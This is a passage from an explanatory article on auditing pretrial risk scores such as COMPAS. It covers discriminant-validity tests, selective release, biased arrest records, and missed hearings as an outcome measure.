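The method doesn't use outcomes after release, so detention can't hide any of its data, which is an unusual advantage in an audit of pretrial scores. But for the same reason, it can't be used to test whether the scores predict future crime. It compares people with similar estimated pasts, who may still pose different risks. Zilka and colleagues recommend that designers give less weight to arrests for offenses such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest varies most between groups.

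### Does the score predict something else?

Another approach is to check whether a score predicts a characteristic it was never meant to predict. This tests what psychologists call *discriminant validity*. A depression questionnaire, for example, lacks it if the answers indicate anxiety just as well.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned this idea into a statistical test in January 2026. The auditor chooses an acceptable outcome, such as rearrest within two years, and an "impermissible" one, such as the defendant's race. The test then has three steps:

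1. Use part of the data to convert the score into two probabilities, one for each outcome.
2. For everyone else, calculate how far each probability was from what was true of that person, and subtract one error from the other.
3. Test whether the errors are significantly larger for the impermissible outcome.

If they are, the score passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the score may be flawed or the sample may be too small.

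COMPAS did not pass the test for either characteristic Coston tried, race or being under 25. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above Coston's threshold of 0.025, which accounted for running two tests. For being under 25, it was about 1. The AUCs were consistent with these results, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

The result for age is weaker than it looks because less common characteristics are easier to guess. By Coston's figures, roughly a quarter of the defendants are under 25, while nearly half have a rearrest. If a score were pure noise, the conversion step would give everyone a probability of about 25 percent of being under 25, with an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The error for rearrest would be about 0.25, so even a random score would seem to predict age better. The comparison with race is fairer, since about half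 of the defendants are Black, but that result was borderline.

A clear pass wouldn't show that a score is unbiased either. If police arrest Black people more readily, a score can predict rearrest well partly by predicting where police look for crime. Coston acknowledges that a score could pass the test even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime. Coston also warns that the data exclude detained defendants, although courts use such scores for everyone, and that a real audit would have to correct for this.

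### Why fixing one problem can make the audit worse

Missing outcomes and biased records can offset each other. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants with the same score, and 40 in each group would offend if released, so the score is fair. Judges release 80 people from A at random, and 32 of them offend. They release 50 people from B, choosing those with lower risk, and 15 of them offend. Police arrest half of A's offenders and two thirds of B's. The recorded rearrest rate is then 20% in both groups, so an audit would correctly find no disparity even though both selective release and unequal arrest rates distort the data.

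| What the auditor corrects | Group A | Group B | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | The score is fair |
| Missing outcomes only | 20% | 27% | The score understates B's risk |
| Unequal recording only | 40% | 30% | The score overstates B's risk |
| Both | 40% | 40% | The score is fair |

The uncorrected audit reaches the right conclusion by luck. An auditor who perfectly recovers the missing outcomes by comparing judges, without correcting for recording rates, will reach the wrong conclusion. So will an auditor who knows the exact recording rates but uses only released defendants.

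Undetected offending also widens the bounds. In the earlier court, which detained 25 percent of its defendants, the worst-case range was 18 to 43 percent. If all the recorded misconduct there were arrests, and there could be one undetected offender for every two people arrested, the offending rate could be as high as 52 percent.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for studying flawed outcome data, lists pretrial risk assessment among the settings where hidden factors, selection and mismeasured outcomes all occur. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) add that the decision itself can change how well the outcome is measured. They reanalyzed data on a medical program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Among people without the need, costs were misleadingly high for 64 percent of those in the program but 37 percent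 of those outside it, probably because closer supervision led to more treatment. The same may happen with bail if officers monitor some defendants more closely and so notice more of their violations.

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that corrects both problems together by weighting cases to make up for selection and adjusting the errors for the recording rates under each decision. In simulations, a model that ignored both problems was right 47 to 56 percent of the time, and a model trained on the true outcomes was right 77 percent of the time. The joint correction was right 73 to 75 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the true recording rates, but 65 to 69 percent when it estimated them.

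A court would struggle to meet the method's conditions. The method needs outside knowledge of the recording rates, or of facts that determine them, such as the true offending rate and a type of defendant who poses no risk. Like other weighting methods, it also fails when judges act on information that is not in the files.

### Missed hearings or new arrests?

Auditors could avoid the problem of undetected crime by looking only at missed hearings, since the court schedules each hearing and knows who came. But courts differ in which absences they tolerate, and if judges excuse one group's absences more often, these records will also be biased.

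Missed court dates are also an imperfect measure of flight. Some people miss court because they are fleeing. Others forget the date, never receive the notice, can't get a ride or time off work, lack childcare, or are ill or in jail somewhere else. Suppose 5 of every 100 defendants flee in both groups, while another 10 in group A and 20 in group B miss a hearing for practical reasons. A score that correctly predicts these totals, 15 percent for A and 25 percent for B, is calibrated for missed hearings but would mislead a judge who is trying to prevent flight. Reminders or transport might help most of the people who account for the 10-point difference, while detaining them would punish them for their circumstances.

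Group disparities in new arrests can also differ from those in missed hearings. In Bernalillo County, Native American defendants had lower odds of a new arrest than Hispanic defendants with the same score, but higher odds of missing a hearing. In Chile, released immigrants and Chileans missed hearings about equally often, but immigrants had fewer new arrests.

The main Chilean test combines these outcomes, so its near-zero coefficient could reflect two real differences that offset each other. For example, immigrants might miss more hearings than Chileans with the same file but have fewer arrests, either because they offend less or because police record fewer of their offenses. Running the test separately for each outcome would show whether this is happening. If the coefficient were close to zero for both, unequal policing would be a less likely explanation for the result, because police have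 little influence over who comes to court.
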